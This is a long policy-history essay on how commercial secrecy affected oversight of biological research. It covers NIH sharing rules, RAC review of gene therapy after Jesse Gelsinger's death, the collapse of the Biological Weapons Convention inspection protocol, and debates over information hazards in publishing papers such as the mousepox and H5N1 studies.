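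Since January 2023 the NIH has required a data plan for all research it funds that produces scientific data, whatever the size of the grant. Scientists must share the data by the time they publish or by the end of the grant, whichever is earlier. If they don't comply, the agency can add conditions to the grant, end it, or count the breach against later applications. Its definition of data leaves out physical specimens, so a laboratory that deposits a mouse's gene sequence can ignore requests for the mouse without breaking this rule. Only the older guidance covers those requests.

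In 2025 the NIH both restricted and expanded access to research. In April it barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled-access databases of human genetic data. From July it required papers from its grants to be free to read on publication, where it had previously allowed a delay of up to a year.

### Where the pressure ran out

Funders and journals could require sharing only from people who wanted grants or publication. Celera took no public money for its genome, and it made the concessions it did to *Science* because Venter wanted to publish there. *Science* also wanted the paper, so it accepted less sharing than its own rules required.

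The public project did more to end Celera's restrictions, and it did not need the company's consent. Subscribers knew that the whole sequence would be free within about two years and paid because they did not want to wait. After 2003 Celera had much less to sell. It ended its subscriptions and gave its data to GenBank in 2005, after turning to drug development and other products. The public project could replace Celera's data because both were sequencing the human genome. A public laboratory cannot recover a company's yeast strain or purification recipe in that way, and it may not know that they exist.

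The National Research Council admitted that if journals held companies to the common standard, some would choose not to publish and would sell access to their data instead. The council was prepared to accept that loss, partly because it doubted that softer rules would lead companies to publish much more. Companies already held some results that they considered too valuable to share on any terms. The council preferred joint projects such as the SNP Consortium, in which drug companies and the Wellcome Trust paid to put common variations in human DNA into the public domain. Such projects suit information that every company needs and none wants a rival to own, unlike a firm's own products and processes. No sharing rule of this period required a company to disclose those to other scientists.

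## Trade secrets and the safety oversight of gene research

A company can keep secrets from other scientists without making anyone less safe, since it may still have to show its files to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs. Secrecy becomes dangerous if it also keeps facts from the officials who check gene research for hazards, or from the public, who need some way to judge whether those officials are doing their job.

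Wright and Wallace thought that industry had brought about secrecy of this wider kind. They pointed to companies' ties with universities, to patents on living things, and to limits on what the public could learn about engineered organisms under government control. (They also thought that industry's demands had weakened plans for inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons.)

The limits on public information matter most for safety. Oversight of gene research was unusually public at first. The RAC debated its rules in open meetings, and the NIH made the documents, more than 4,000 pages by 1978, available in about 600 public libraries. Anyone who thought the committee had misjudged a risk could look up the evidence and object. Companies with trade secrets could not easily work this openly. When a company brought a secret process to the NIH, officials had to either promise confidentiality,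 which kept outsiders from catching the officials' mistakes, or do without the information they needed to catch the company's.

To support this argument, the record would have to show that commercial secrecy kept overseers or the public from getting information they needed.

### Rules for grant holders only

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, openly acknowledged the limits of the 1976 guidelines, which were not regulations and used the word "should" in most of their instructions. He recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford that July to extend them to all research, public and private. Other federal agencies agreed to apply them to the work they funded. But a committee of those agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new law could bind everyone else, and members of Congress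 introduced 12 bills in two years. Some would have licensed laboratories, and one approach was to stop the research until somebody had assessed the risks.

Licensing would have put companies' research plans in government files, and *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* (Whale, 1977) explained why that alarmed them. Anyone could request a federal agency's documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's exemption for trade secrets allowed officials to withhold them but did not require it, and an appeals court had already declined to enforce one agency's promise of confidentiality. Agencies had only ten days to decide on a request. A former FDA commissioner had complained that about 90% of the requests his agency received were industrial espionage.

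Whale also worried about patents. A laboratory would have to file its plan before doing the experiment, and so before anyone knew what might be patentable. If the plan became public, the inventors could lose the chance to get a patent, especially abroad.

Universities had the same worry, and their research plans had less legal protection than a company's plans for the same experiments. In 1974 the appeals court in Washington had ruled that a noncommercial scientist's research design could not be a trade secret, because the scientist was not in trade. Latker (1977), in *Federal Register Notice of August 15, 1977*, gave the view of the patent counsel at the government department that included the NIH, arguing that it was very difficult, if not impossible, to tell at the design stage which parts of an experiment would turn out to be valuable. He supported a clause in a House bill that would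 have exempted all research plans from release. Whale wanted a similar exemption, except when public health or safety required release.

So lawmakers had a way to bind companies without exposing their secrets, and at least one bill included it. Two bills got through committee, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Fredrickson attributes this to strong appeals to Congress from scientists and their organisations, who were alarmed by heavy penalties among other things, and to legislators losing interest. University biologists appear to have done at least as much as company lawyers to stop the bills.

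A milder bill in January 1980 would have required laboratories outside the guidelines to tell the government what genetic engineering they were doing. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, records no action on it. This was a more serious failure for oversight, because the bill would have required little more than a list.

### What the committee could see

Johnson reports that most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Fredrickson admitted in his history that the NIH had limited power to protect the proprietary data companies sent to the RAC. The NIH therefore wrote protections into the guidelines. A company could mark information as confidential and could ask beforehand whether the NIH would have to release a document. The guidelines also included a reminder to RAC members that disclosing trade secrets could be a crime. A later edition (NIH,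 1994) still had a separate section called "Voluntary Compliance."

Federal law presumed that advisory committees would meet in public but let officials close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets. The RAC could therefore debate in public which experiments needed which precautions, and hear about a particular company's process in private. Companies needed special permission to grow engineered bacteria in volumes above ten litres, and the committee considered their plans in closed session. Outsiders could read the general rule but not judge how the committee had applied it. The RAC had no inspectors and saw only what companies chose to send, and the law did not require them to send anything.

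Commercial secrecy was part of the reason for this gap in the NIH's information, but the NIH gave up far more information because its advisers had come to think the risks were small. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used one weakened strain of *E. coli*, K-12. In January 1980 the NIH told many scientists working with the strain to notify only a committee at their own institution, and in July 1981 it exempted the work almost entirely. These changes removed university experiments from the NIH's view as well as company ones.

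Nobody seems to have shown that this secrecy caused harm. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, a presidential commission on medical ethics heard from experts in 1980 and found the government's oversight of biological hazards adequate in both research and industrial production. By the mid-1980s scientists had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments, and one of them, quoted by the National Academies, said there had not been "a sniffle".

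Such statements would be more convincing if companies had been obliged to report accidents, since a technician's illness at a private plant might never have reached the NIH. But academics all over the world were working with the same strain, and they did not fall ill either. Oversight of industry was probably incomplete for some years, but this did not matter much because the work turned out to be safer than its overseers had feared.

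The breaches that became public came from universities. UCSF's researchers used an uncertified plasmid in the race for the insulin gene. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and lost several grants as a result. These cases do not show that companies behaved better, because the rules did not bind companies and so companies could not breach them.

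### The missing reports in gene therapy

Gene therapy was a harder test of the system because patients could be hurt. Doctors put a working gene into a patient's cells, usually with a vector, a disabled virus that carries the gene. In the early 1990s the RAC publicly reviewed every proposed trial subject to NIH rules, and the NIH's director decided whether it could go ahead. Patterson told senators in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D.* (2000) that more than 4,000 patients had taken part by then. About nine in ten of the 372 registered trials were first-stage studies, which test whether a treatment is safe before later studies test whether it works.

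Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder. In September 1999 he died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors gave him a corrective gene carried by an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds. His doctors reported the death to the NIH at once and said they thought the treatment had caused it. The NIH then wrote to about 70 researchers using the same or a similar method and asked for their safety data, including reports of all adverse events.

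According to California Healthline's news summary *Gene Therapy*, the answers contained reports of 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which the NIH had never seen. Researchers had reported fewer than 6% properly and on time. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) had already described newspaper reports of at least six deaths that the NIH had not heard about, and of an investigator who asked officials and RAC members to keep another death confidential.

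At a meeting on 2 and 3 September 1999, about two weeks before Gelsinger died, the RAC declared that nobody should mark adverse event reports as confidential, even in part. In November the NIH proposed adding this to its guidelines. In its official notice, quoted in *NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies*, the NIH said that some investigators and sponsors had begun to mark trial plans or adverse events confidential, "thereby precluding RAC review". The RAC reviewed in public, so marking a document confidential could stop the review even when the NIH had the document.

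### Two agencies with different rules

A researcher in a gene therapy trial usually answered to both the FDA and the NIH. Both agencies defined a serious adverse event as roughly a death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, a lasting disability or a birth defect. The table shows how their rules differed in 1999.

| | FDA | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported | The trial's sponsor, often a company | The researcher in charge |
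| Trials covered | All | Those with NIH money, or at institutions with NIH money for recombinant DNA research |
| Events covered | Serious, unexpected, and possibly caused by the treatment | Every serious event, whatever the cause |
| Deadline | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 | Immediately |
| Power to stop a trial | Yes | No |
| Public access to reports | Normally only if the sponsor agreed | Yes |

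The NIH's channel was unusually open for drug testing. *Safety Reports and Adverse Events for Human Gene Transfer Protocols* (2000), a list the NIH prepared for a RAC meeting, names GTI/Novartis as the sponsor of a brain tumour trial and describes a patient whose blood cell counts fell, possibly because of the drug. Someone considering joining that trial could have read this. The FDA could not have published the same information without the company's permission, unless the FDA commissioner decided that public health required it.

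After Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped the trial, looked for others in which doctors put adenovirus into patients' blood vessels, warned their sponsors, and asked them to change their patient consent forms. In October it halted two cancer trials that used high doses. Commercial confidentiality kept patients and outside scientists from seeing the evidence and checking the FDA's judgement, but it did not prevent the FDA from acting on a danger it knew about.

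The FDA agreed that from November 1999 it would tell the NIH whenever a sponsor sent it a serious report. But the FDA's confidentiality rules still applied to the information, so if the NIH wanted to publish details, it had to ask the researcher for them again.

### Secrecy, confusion or neglect

Some of the 652 missing reports probably came from confusion about the rules rather than concealment. The guidelines did not define a serious adverse event, and the NIH read the term very broadly. Many patients in these trials were already dying. If a cancer patient died of cancer, the researcher had to report the death to the NIH immediately but might not have to report it to the FDA until the annual summary. A researcher who followed the FDA's rules carefully could easily have broken the NIH's without knowing it.

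Neglect explains the missing reports at least as well as secrecy does. When senators asked why the NIH had received only 39 of the 691 reports, officials had "no explanation", according to California Healthline. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that researchers simply did not take the NIH's role seriously. They had some reason not to. In July 1996 the NIH had proposed abolishing the RAC, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). It kept the committee after protests, but in October 1997 the RAC lost its power to approve trials. Patterson pointed out that the duty to report had never changed, but researchers might have doubted that reporting to a committee without that power mattered much.

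The failure in the Pennsylvania trial seems to have been neglect more than secrecy. FDA inspectors found that the team had not promptly told the agency about liver reactions in earlier volunteers that were serious enough to halt the trial. The FDA would have kept those reports from competitors, so fear of losing a trade secret cannot explain why the team did not submit them promptly. Money may still have had an influence. James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company, Genovo, with an interest in the research. But stronger secrecy protections would not have dealt with an interest in keeping the trial going, which is different from an interest in hiding a method.

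The direct evidence of commercial secrecy is mainly the reports that investigators or sponsors had marked confidential. No published count seems to show how many there were, or how many of the 652 missing events came from company-backed trials. According to the Pink Sheet's *NIH-FDA Gene Therapy Trial Adverse Event Reporting Study Under Way*, the NIH and FDA agreed in December 1999 to compare how many events each had received. Such a comparison could help separate the causes of missing reports. If an event covered by the FDA's rules reached neither agency, that points to neglect. If it reached the FDA but not the NIH, the cause could be confusion or a wish to keep it out of the public file.

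Responsibility is also hard to divide between universities and companies. The NIH's rules required the researcher in charge, who usually worked at a university or hospital, to report, but company sponsors often sent in the reports. From the evidence, I think confusion and neglect, by academics as much as anyone, account for most of the reports the NIH did not receive, and confidentiality made the damage worse. The FDA had better records, but the law kept it from publishing them.

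### The industry's objections

The NIH asked a working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and members of the public what to do. In its July 2000 report, *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research*, the group agreed unanimously that no patient should enter a trial until the RAC had finished reviewing it. At the time, researchers could enrol patients in a novel trial before the RAC had discussed it, so its advice might come too late to protect them.

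The members could not agree on how adverse events should be reported. Some wanted researchers to report only to the FDA, arguing that two systems confused people and did little for safety. Three others wanted every serious event, whether or not it was related to the treatment, to go to a central office at once and become public as soon as possible, without patients' names. The majority wanted the NIH to keep receiving reports directly because the FDA could not publish the reports it received. They also wanted both agencies to use the same definitions and deadlines, and experts to analyse the reports before anyone presented them to the public.

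Seachrist, covering a RAC meeting for the news service BioWorld, reported that some of the committee's own members also objected to the new reporting standards their colleagues had drafted.

In December 2000 the NIH proposed matching most of its definitions and deadlines to the FDA's, setting up a board to look for patterns in safety reports, and barring anyone from treating those reports as trade secrets. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's trade association, objected most to the last of these. Its *Recombinant DNA Research* called the proposal unlawful as well as unwise.

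The association's legal argument began with the freedom-of-information exemption that Whale had thought too weak in 1977. By 2001 the courts had made it much stronger. In 1999 the appeals court in Washington had applied it to files on four abandoned drugs, including adverse event reports. The association argued that the Trade Secrets Act made it a crime for officials or RAC members to release anything the exemption covered, and that publishing the reports would take companies' property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. It said the NIH could not override these limits by declaring a commitment to openness, because Congress had already decided how to balance the public's interest against the companies'.

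The association also said that safety reports could help competitors. The number of adverse events could show how many patients a company had enrolled and how quickly its trial was moving. Combined with information on doses, the reports could show how much of a drug patients could tolerate. An unexpected side effect might suggest a new use for the drug, and the company could lose the chance to patent that use. Most gene therapy companies had nothing to sell yet and depended on investors, who would not pay for results that rivals could get for free. The association quoted the NIH, which had made nearly the same point in a court case that January.

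It also objected to having two regulators. Congress had charged the FDA with regulating drug trials, and the NIH with doing and funding research. The NIH's guidelines had grown from laboratory precautions into a second set of rules for companies, but the NIH had not followed the procedures that federal agencies normally have to follow when they regulate. Few hospitals suitable for such trials could do without NIH money, so companies had little real choice about complying.

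Finally, the association warned that people would misread raw reports, and a trial in Houston gave it a good example. Representative Henry Waxman of California asked for the 652 reports at the end of January 2000 and received them nine days later, according to his office's *Gene Therapy*. In February he accused the NIH of failing to follow up the deaths of 38 patients in the trial. The NIH answered that it had found nothing to link the deaths to gene therapy, California Healthline reported. The patients had lung cancer, and the association says a later review attributed none of the deaths to the treatment.

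This supports the working group's wish for expert analysis but is a weaker argument for confidentiality. By the association's account, a government scientist corrected the mistake at a RAC meeting, with evidence the public could hear. If the reports had been secret, Waxman would not have made the mistake, but nobody outside the government could have checked whether the NIH had looked into the deaths properly.

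The association proposed that government employees, bound by the Trade Secrets Act, read the reports in private and publish a summary every quarter. Officials could then have spotted a dangerous vector and warned people about it, but the summaries would not have told patients what had happened to the last few people in their own trial. That is the most useful thing to know in a first-stage study, which may have only a dozen volunteers.

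### What the NIH decided, and what became of the RAC

In October 2000 the NIH accepted the change to the review process, which required researchers to wait for the RAC before treating anyone. It settled the dispute over reports in November 2001. The new rule kept the common definitions and deadlines and created the board of experts, but dropped the ban on claims of secrecy. Researchers could label data as confidential or a trade secret, and the NIH would decide whether the label was justified. If it was, and the data bore on an important safety question, the NIH would ask the owner's permission to release them.

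Under the compromise, the company had to justify secrecy, whereas under the FDA's rules the official had to justify disclosure. The NIH also received fewer urgent reports, because researchers could leave deaths that they had expected, or that plainly had another cause, for a yearly summary. This probably made the reports easier to use, but it relied on each researcher to judge what had caused a death.

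The RAC's role then shrank as gene therapy became less unusual. In 2013 a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that most trials no longer needed the RAC's public review. From 2016 the RAC reviewed trials only in exceptional cases. In April 2019 the NIH stopped requiring researchers to register gene therapy trials with it or send it safety reports, saying that the FDA already did this work. The NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and gave it the broader task of advising on new biotechnologies.

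The industry's complaint about duplicated regulation thus prevailed, but only after nearly two decades and mostly because officials had become confident in the field. The FDA still receives the safety reports and can stop a trial. A 2007 law requires sponsors of many trials to publish their results, including harms, in a public register, but it exempts first-stage trials. Since 2017, the NIH has required publication of results from the first-stage trials it funds. When a company funds a first-stage trial of a gene therapy, its safety reports go to the FDA in confidence, and a second agency no longer publishes them.

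## Trade secrets and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention

FDA inspectors can look inside a drug plant, and the law obliges them to keep its secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it gives nobody similar access to laboratories and factories to check compliance. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to the convention that would have sent inspectors to some of these sites. The United States rejected it, partly because of the risk to companies' secrets. Wright and Wallace thought that industry had weakened the plan, so the protocol's failure is a good test of how much commercial secrecy can damage oversight.

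### A ban without inspectors

When diplomats drafted the convention, many governments thought biological weapons had little military use, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues). President Nixon had renounced the American ones in 1969 and no other country admitted to having any, so there were no declared stockpiles to inspect. By contrast, several countries had admitted owning chemical weapons before the treaty that banned them, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001).

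A government that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was breaking it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and caused a serious outbreak. From 1987 governments exchanged information about their laboratories, but many sent incomplete reports or none.

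Under one of the protocol's three additions, each country would have declared every year the sites most useful to a weapons maker, such as laboratories with the strictest containment and some vaccine plants. Dando's 1998 briefing *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* describes a draft form made up largely of yes-or-no questions and broad ranges. A plant would report, for example, whether it used thousands or tens of thousands of litres of culture medium, but not what the medium contained. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites and Italy about 40.

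Second, a country that had evidence of a violation could request a challenge investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak. Governments disagreed about how hard it should be to start one. Under a "red light" rule, an investigation would go ahead unless three-quarters of the protocol's governing council voted to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, which appealed to people worried about company secrets, it would need three-quarters in favour. On a council of 60, 16 members could ensure that an investigation went ahead under the first rule or block it under the second.

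Routine visits were the third and most disputed part, because they required no suspicion of a violation. Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random and others to clear up a doubtful point in a declaration. The final draft would have limited each country to seven random visits a year, while the FDA alone made about 22,000 inspections a year. Each random visit would have involved at most four people for two days, and they could not have taken samples.

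Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, explained how inspections and challenge investigations were meant to work together. A legitimate factory is the best place to hide a weapons programme, because its tanks, staff and deliveries need no explanation. If inspectors might visit, a violator has to move to a secret site and conceal every sign of activity. Anyone who noticed that site could ask for a challenge investigation.

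### What a visitor might learn

Drug companies worried most about losing their microbes. A firm may spend years developing a strain that makes a product well, and a rival that obtained a few cells could grow as many as it wanted. Klotz and colleagues' article appeared with a note on a 1999 American bill, which warned that losing a single strain during an arms control visit could cost billions of dollars.

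A visitor could also learn a company's secrets just by looking. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave two examples in July 2001. A plant's total capacity shows how large a market the company expects and how much it might earn. The ordinary arrangement of the plant's equipment may make it more efficient than its competitors. Covering the equipment might not be enough, since an inspector could work out the rest from what remained visible.

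Companies also feared for their reputations. A visit under a weapons treaty might alarm customers, and a company that concealed too much from inspectors might seem to be hiding a weapon. A rival or hostile government could make a false accusation that the company could disprove only by revealing its secrets. The drug makers' association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), also warned in a 1998 position paper that regulatory costs would affect the price of medicines (quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*).

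The negotiators responded with managed access, rules that let the host limit what inspectors see if it makes every reasonable effort to answer their questions another way. Inspectors and hosts would first negotiate where the team could go and what it could do. Staff could then put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit how long inspectors stayed in a room or the angle from which they viewed it. The host could also let the team choose a few buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

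Barbara Hatch Rosenberg argued in *Allergic Reaction* (2001) that inspectors need to see what a site is capable of and judge whether that fits its stated purpose. For example, if inspectors want to know whether a plant that says it makes an industrial enzyme could be growing anthrax, the manager might cover the panel that shows the temperature and feeding schedule and refuse to identify the strain, but let them see the size of the tanks and the lack of equipment for containing a deadly microbe. United Nations inspectors in Iraq were good at noticing mismatches between a site's capabilities and its stated purpose, though they found it harder to get proof.

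Rosenberg chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for a strong protocol. In August 2000 she and other members of the group published a paper, the article by Klotz and colleagues, with members of a PhRMA committee. Both organisations supported annual declarations and challenge investigations, though they differed on details. The federation thought routine visits were essential, while PhRMA thought they were not worth the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

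Both also wanted managed access to apply to every kind of visit. They proposed that American law let a site's managers, instead of the government, decide what inspectors could see. Companies would approve declarations about their own sites and comment on proposed inspectors, who would have to sign confidentiality agreements.

The drug makers had therefore accepted challenge investigations, the most intrusive kind of inspection, and rejected routine visits, the mildest. This makes sense for a company, because an honest firm could expect never to face a challenge investigation, while any declared site might receive a routine visit.

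### The Russians at Pfizer

An earlier inspection arrangement had also made the industry more wary of international inspections. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to let each other's officials visit biological sites, because the Americans and British suspected that the Soviet weapons programme had not ended. The Russians kept them out of the areas they most wanted to see. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, and the State Department, which coordinated the visit, handled it poorly. The three governments had abandoned the arrangement by 1996.

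The visit took place before negotiations on the protocol began, so it did not test the protocol's safeguards. The protocol's inspectors would have been permanent staff of an international organisation, bound by its confidentiality rules, instead of officials from a rival country. But the visit gave companies a reason to doubt that their own government would protect them, which may be why the joint paper called for managers to control access.

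Other governments tested the safeguards. Rosenberg counted 12 trial visits, half of them multinational, and all the reports concluded that hosts could protect confidential information. Pearson and colleagues list trials at vaccine plants, drug factories and biodefence laboratories in countries including Switzerland and Iran. These were friendly exercises, mostly run by governments that wanted the protocol, so they provide little evidence of what a skilled spy might learn. The United States, whose companies were most worried, submitted no trial reports of its own to the negotiators.

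### Did industry sink the protocol?

By July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had endorsed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July Mahley told them that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The full speech is in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch or deter cheats. He said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to biological weapons, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep an accurate list. Countries would declare only some of their sites, inspectors would visit only some of those, and most visits would take place in countries that were unlikely to cheat. In his view, even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete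 information.

He also thought that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and secret work on defence against biological weapons, of which the United States did more than any other participant. He feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack existing limits on exports of sensitive equipment, and added that parts of the draft would make it hard to get the Senate's consent.

Mahley said that no modification would work, and his main argument would have applied even if companies had no trade secrets to protect. If trade secrets had been the deciding issue, the United States could have asked for stronger protection instead.

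Commercial secrecy could still have done harm earlier, by weakening the draft so much that officials could call it useless. Rosenberg accused the United States of something like this. It had argued against declaring production plants other than those that made vaccines, got sampling banned from visits, and replaced managed access with rules that gave hosts even more control. Its officials then complained that the draft left out relevant sites. But not all of these changes were made to benefit companies. The United States also insisted on exceptions for biodefence laboratories, and the Defense Department and the CIA had secret research that visits might have exposed.

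Rosenberg believed that officials had encouraged companies to object and then used the objections "as a shield" for concerns they did not want to state. She campaigned for the protocol, but the officials' statements give her some support. In September 2000 Mahley had told Congress that companies had not lost secrets through chemical weapons inspections, and that he was confident biology would be equally protected by the time any protocol took effect. Ten months later, after a change of president, he gave a speech calling the risk unacceptable. Three days after that, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said on television that the protocol would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors "start poking around American pharmaceutical companies". As Pearson and colleagues note, the draft did not provide for national inspectors.

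The industry was divided over inspection. Rosenberg says that European drug and biotechnology companies, often parts of the same multinationals as American ones, cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. The scientists Dando interviewed at American companies knew little about the talks but supported the measures, especially if these built on controls they already worked under. He concluded that factors other than secrecy strongly influenced the industry's leaders.

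In 2010 Mahley gave another explanation, which Dando and Whitby (2024) quote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*. He wrote that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, and that officials worked out why other countries' proposals would not suit the United States but nobody made them come up with better ones.

Industry's demands for control over access weakened the proposed inspections, and this added to doubts in Washington about whether they would work. But the government bears most of the responsibility. Any industry will try to limit its regulation, and officials are supposed to weigh its wishes against national security. These officials had also made companies more suspicious through the Pfizer visit, and they had their own secrets to protect.

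The protocol might have failed even with American support, because every participating country had to agree to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*, China, Iran, Pakistan and others had serious objections to the draft, and the hard-line developing countries were no keener on a protocol than the United States seemed to be.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspection

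The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already sent inspectors to private factories. The American chemical industry had helped to write its rules on managed access, and the biological negotiators copied them almost word for word. Mahley thought the comparison was misleading because the ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials, whereas almost any sizeable biological site could be converted to make weapons.

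Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* describes other problems that biology causes for inspectors. An army needs tons of a chemical weapon, but a small amount of a microbe can be enough, and a modern plant can grow that amount from a starter culture in days. The plant's cleaning system could then remove the traces within hours. Nerve gas such as sarin has no peaceful use, but vaccine makers need dangerous microbes, so an inspector who finds such a microbe may still have to guess what it is for.

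These are good reasons to expect fewer discoveries from a biological visit, but they do not mean it would reveal more trade secrets. The protocol would also have been less burdensome than the strictest parts of the chemical treaty. The table uses figures from Pearson and colleagues to compare the chemical inspections planned for 2000 with their estimate for the protocol's random visits.

| Type of site | Sites | Visits a year | Visits per 100 sites |
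|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons agents and their closest ingredients | 35 | 25 | 70 |
| Other high-risk chemicals | 178 | 67 | 38 |
| Risky chemicals with large commercial uses | 429 | 34 | 8 |
| Other organic chemical plants | 5,500 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Biological sites under the protocol | 2,500 | about 90 | 3.6 |

At that rate, a declared biological site could expect a random visit about once every 28 years. Chemical inspectors went regularly only to the most sensitive plants, so Mahley exaggerated when he said that the treaty's inspectors visited every such facility "on a regular and repeated basis".

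The drug industry argued that it would lose more from a leak than a chemical company would. This is plausible, since a stolen microbe can reproduce, but the ban on sampling during visits addressed much of the concern. Many drug companies could also already be inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they make most medicines chemically and the treaty covers toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

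Political leadership probably explains more of the difference. George H. W. Bush pushed for the chemical treaty as both vice-president and president. Bill Clinton endorsed the biological protocol but, according to Rosenberg, left it to mid-level officials who could not agree. The need for the chemical treaty was also more obvious, since countries had admitted to having stockpiles and someone had to verify their destruction. Even so, the Clinton administration had to accept 28 conditions to get the Senate's consent to it.

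### The talks since 2001

At a review conference that began in November 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from collapsing. Formal talks on verification did not resume for two decades. Some people in industry kept working on verification. In 2004, a group of American drug and biotechnology experts convened by CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposed a way to monitor commercial sites while protecting companies' secrets.

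In 2022 the United States said that governments should again explore what might work, including "possible verification measures". The convention's members set up a working group that could discuss anything, including legally binding rules, and gave it until December 2026 to finish. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes an August 2026 session in which delegates spent much of the time in small informal groups and formally adopted only a short procedural report. A week later, officials circulated the seventh revision of the group's draft main report.

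The group was meeting again on 7 December when UN secretary-general António Guterres sent it a video message. He warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, and said the convention still provided no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

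## Did secrecy keep dangerous biological knowledge from spreading?

Guterres's warning can support an argument for secrecy as easily as one for inspection. If new tools make biological weapons easier to develop, a detailed paper on a dangerous virus may help somebody who could not have used it twenty years ago, so a field that publishes less may be safer. American nuclear research has followed this principle since 1946, when Congress made all information about nuclear weapons secret until the government chose to release it. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, cite that law and suggest that some biology should stay out of the public domain too.

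In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea without details. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, also lists the "attention hazard", in which someone draws attention to a danger that is already public.

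### The case for keeping quiet

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that information is replacing physical samples as the main security concern in biology. Governments have much more practice securing anthrax samples than controlling gene sequences, which anyone can copy and which become more dangerous as making DNA gets cheaper.

Scientists also have little reason to withhold such findings. The sharing rules that followed the genome race reward openness even when a result could be dangerous, and universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work.

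Public concern about biological weapons can encourage others to pursue them. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that Japan started its biological weapons programme after Western powers renounced such weapons in the 1920s, because the renunciation made the weapons seem useful. They also cite a report that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to try it.

Smith and Sandbrink are more concerned with what scientists now publish alongside their papers. Supporters of open science want researchers to share computer code, full datasets and step-by-step protocols so that others can check the work. Most of biology benefits from this, but a detailed protocol can make up for some of the hands-on skill that untrained people lack. In a few fields, leaving out a step may stop someone who intends harm, though it also frustrates honest readers.

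Journals can no longer screen every paper before it becomes public, because scientists can post preprints without them. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers screened or moderated papers before posting them. They also know of a paper that the main biology server rejected over public-health concerns. It later appeared on another server, whose description of its checks did not mention security.

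### Mousepox, bird flu and horsepox

Arguments about particular papers have been less tidy. Only one of the three best-known disputes involved a company's money.

| Study | Who paid | Who decided on publication | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Public research bodies in Australia | The researchers and the Australian government | Nothing |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–2012 | The US government | The journals, after American and Dutch officials stepped in | Both papers, for some months |
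| Horsepox, 2018 | Tonix, an American drug company | The journal *PLOS ONE* | Nothing of substance |

The Australian team was looking for a way to control wild mice and unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers feared that somebody could defeat the smallpox vaccine in the same way. The government thought publication was safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make the same mistake with a virus that spreads among people. Critics thought publication only endangered the public. Other scientists at the same institution wrote that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have tried the experiment. If the result was predictable, keeping it secret would have protected little. Some experts also credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since the result raised the possibility that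 a vaccine might not be enough.

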